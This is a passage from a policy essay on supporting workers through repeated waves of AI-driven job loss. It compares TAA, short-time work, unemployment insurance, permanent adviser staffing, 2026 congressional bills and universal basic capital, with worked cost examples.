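The change would also cost more. At $8,100 a year, the clerk would reach TAA's $10,000 limit after 15 months, so Congress would have to raise the limit for the change to have its full effect. For a second layoff like this one, payments would be two and a quarter times as large. On the American estimates for workers around 50, that would raise average payments from about $2,970 to $6,700 per eligible worker, or about $6,800 including administrative costs. The government's estimated savings of about $10,800 would still cover this,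 but the extra taxes alone, about $3,500, would not. A program without TAA's long unemployment benefits might therefore not pay for itself.

Ordinary unemployment benefits have a similar weakness, because they too depend on recent pay. A worker who loses a new job within a few months may not have earned enough to qualify again.

Another program is designed for jobs that will come back. Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, pays part of the lost wages when a firm cuts hours instead of staff. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) credits it with helping Germany become the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. The program suits a recession because customers eventually return. If software has taken over a clerk's work, short-time work would mostly delay the layoff, though the delay could help if the clerk used the free hours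 to train for another role.

A programmer who leaves San Jose for a finance job in New York may arrive just before AI starts displacing finance workers. Relocation payments would hold up better if people could claim them more than once, and aid to places would have to outlast any one wave.

### Should help depend on why the job disappeared?

TAA required proof that trade had caused a layoff, which was hard to establish even with import statistics and the power to subpoena company records. Hyman found that about 80% of workers had their petitions judged by investigators who approved between 20% and 80% of cases, which suggests most cases were hard to judge.

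Imports appear in customs records but the use of AI does not, so it can be hard to tell whether AI caused a layoff. For example, an insurer might cut 30 clerks after buying new software, losing a large client and facing higher interest rates, all in the same year. If workers displaced by AI received better benefits, companies would also have more reason to blame AI for ordinary cuts.

Repeated waves make the test less fair as well as harder. Suppose the insurance clerk loses the first job to AI, takes work in a restaurant and loses that job when the restaurant closes for reasons unrelated to AI. A cause-based program would pay nothing for the second layoff, although the clerk would not have been working there without the first.

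The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed extending TAA to workers displaced by technology, with the Labor Department keeping a list of affected occupations. Applicants would then have less to prove. But a list works best if the same occupations stay at risk for years. If each wave reaches new occupations and officials add them only once job losses show up in the data, the first people displaced in every wave will not benefit from the list.

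The alternative is to help everyone who loses a job. Equitable Growth favors a much higher floor of support for all displaced workers, with extra help for people who face unusual harm from AI. It argues that it would be perverse to treat a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more generously than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason.

The main argument for limiting aid to workers displaced by AI is cost, because ordinary layoffs and closures vastly outnumber the job cuts that companies attribute to AI. But many people who lose jobs find new ones quickly, and their unemployment benefits then stop. A universal program could limit its cost by starting its more generous benefits only after several months without work, when lasting losses become more likely.

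The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for relying on unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state and responds to any kind of shock. *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, from the workers' rights group NELP, also supports unemployment insurance but describes it as weaker, because many states have cut how much it pays, who gets it and for how long since the Great Recession. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that Congress did not design it for people who have to change occupations.

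Unemployment insurance is designed for workers who will soon find similar work, so it can cover basic expenses during each wave but cannot replace the other programs. A major advantage is that nobody has to decide which wave displaced a worker.

### Keeping capacity between waves

A program that responds to petitions builds its capacity after layoffs have begun. After TAA's 2009 expansion, investigators took about 18 months to catch up. If waves arrived every two years, that would leave only about six months before the next one.

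Temporary funding makes this worse. In the 1980s, states had to apply for new TAA administrative money every year, which discouraged them from hiring permanent staff to advise workers. The same problem occurred on a larger scale during the pandemic. According to NELP, Congress had to create three new programs while record numbers of claims reached agencies whose funding was at a 50-year low.

Permanent staff cost money between waves, but the benefit may be much larger. In an invented example, 10,000 people lose their jobs every two years, and one adviser can help 200 people a year.

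| | Hires after each wave | Keeps 50 advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers | 10 at first, 10 more every six months, then back to 10 | 50 throughout |
| Time to help all 10,000 | 2 years | 1 year |
| Average wait | 15 months | 6 months |
| Adviser-years paid for in each two-year cycle | 50 | 100 |

If an adviser costs $100,000 a year, the permanent team costs an extra $5 million per wave, or $500 per displaced worker. That is less than a week's pay in a $36,000 job, so it would be worthwhile even if getting help nine months earlier put people back to work only a week sooner.

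If every laid-off worker can use the service, ordinary layoffs will keep the permanent team busy in the second year and until the next wave. A program for AI layoffs alone would have to either keep idle staff between waves or help people slowly when the next wave came.

### What Congress, companies and researchers propose

In March 2026, Equitable Growth drew three principles from TAA's history:

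- **Commitment.** Governments should match the scale of help to the scale of job losses, accept that some money will reach people outside the target group, and stop using assistance as a bargaining chip in other disputes. Congress created a trust fund in 1974 that was meant to grow with imports, but the government never put it into effect.
- **Speed.** Help should begin when a job is at risk, not after it has gone. The law should limit how long approval can take and automatically qualify people in high-risk occupations or industries.
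- **Agency.** Workers should have good advice and real choices, and a say in how programs run. In the 1960s, the meatpacker Armour and its unions ran an automation fund that improved its mix of retraining and moving help as it learned from early failures.

The evidence is strongest for fast assistance, since long gaps between jobs are associated with lasting losses in pay. Commitment matters more when waves repeat, because a program that lapses after the first wave will not be ready for the second. The case for giving workers agency is mostly historical. Equitable Growth itself warns against simply giving people large training vouchers, because weakly regulated for-profit schools have a poor record.

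Most early bills in Congress on AI and work aimed at better information. The research organization GovAI's policy brief *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, which concentrate on data and training, including pilot programs. GovAI doubts whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether pilots could expand fast enough if the effects arrive quickly.

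One of the six, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would add questions about AI to federal surveys. Its Republican and Democratic sponsors were still seeking support in July 2026, according to an article on Senator Jim Banks's website (2026). Senator Ted Budd's *Budd, Warner Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact* (2026) announced a similar bill, the Workforce Transparency Act, in April. Timely data would be especially useful under repeated waves because it could show a new wave early enough to warn people.

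Democrats have since introduced three bills that would spend more:

- **Jobs.** Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced the token-tax bill on August 7, which would fund jobs if AI causes mass unemployment.
- **A permanent fund.** Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, from September, would create an "AI Horizon Fund" out of taxes on technology companies, as Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports. Supporters quoted in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say it would pay for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net.
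- **Longer benefits.** Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, from October 23, would set national minimum standards for unemployment insurance and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks, up from the usual maximum of 26, when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.

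All three are proposals, not law, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

Kelly's fund looks best suited to repeated waves, because taxes could build it up before the next wave arrives. The other two depend partly on a crisis. About 7.7 million more people would have to be unemployed for the rate to rise from its current 4.0% to 8.5%. A national trigger at 8.5% would not have been reached during the first years of the China shock, when unemployment peaked at 6.3%. Several moderate waves could each push people out of the labor force without reaching it. Wyden's minimum standards would help in any wave and are probably the more valuable part of the bill.

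Equitable Growth lists an October 2025 policy paper by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, among the documents that point to TAA as a model, and says such proposals are often made with little thought to what worked and what didn't. A copy of TAA would keep its two worst features for repeated waves, the requirement to prove the cause of job loss and the delay in adding capacity.

Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by Brookings in autumn 2026, works out the costs of a new kind of insurance against AI disruption. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published that November, argues that uncertainty about AI's pace is no reason to delay help that workers could use today.

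### Owning capital as a hedge

Every program described so far tries to get people back to a good wage. David Autor also wants people to have income that doesn't come from work. He told Gardels that most people are "unhedged", because they have nothing else to fall back on if their skills lose their value. Under his preferred policy, universal basic capital, everyone would own investments. The government could start an account for each child and let it grow.

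Giving everyone ownership of capital would suit repeated waves partly because nobody would have to prove why a job disappeared, report their last salary or guess which occupation is safe. Autor prefers it to a universal basic income because he thinks voters would resent permanent transfers from the rich to everyone else. He also argues that democracies listen to people who are seen as contributing to the economy, and that ownership would make everyone a contributor.

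The biggest objection is that the accounts take decades to grow. If the government puts $5,000 into an account at birth and it grows by 5% a year after inflation, the owner would have about $45,000 at age 45. Withdrawing 4% a year would provide $1,800, a fifth of the clerk's first $9,000 loss. Someone who is already 45 when the account opens would have only about $8,100 at 55, enough for $325 a year.

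Covering the whole $9,000 at the same rate would take $225,000. Giving that much to each of about 170 million American workers would cost $38 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. Giving $5,000 to each newborn would cost about $18 billion a year. AI Frontiers reports that Autor and the economist Neil Thompson want to start experiments now because spreading ownership widely would take decades even in the most ambitious case.

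The hedge could also fail when people need it most. AI Frontiers cites research finding that up to 90% of job losses from automation come in the first year of a recession, when share prices usually fall too. Owners who had to sell then would miss much of the later growth, and owners who weren't allowed to sell would get no help with living costs. The account might also miss AI's profits if they go mainly to private companies or if competition forces companies to pass the gains on to customers.

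Autor's political objection to basic income, that the rich would ask why others have a right to their property, also applies to the taxes or company shares that would fund these accounts. The accounts may still be easier to defend once people own them. AI Frontiers argues that they create lasting property rights, whereas a basic income needs political support every year.

Brookings points out that these ideas address different problems on very different time scales. Unemployment insurance could help someone who loses a job next spring. Accounts opened for babies in 2027 would be too small to soften any wave before mid-century.
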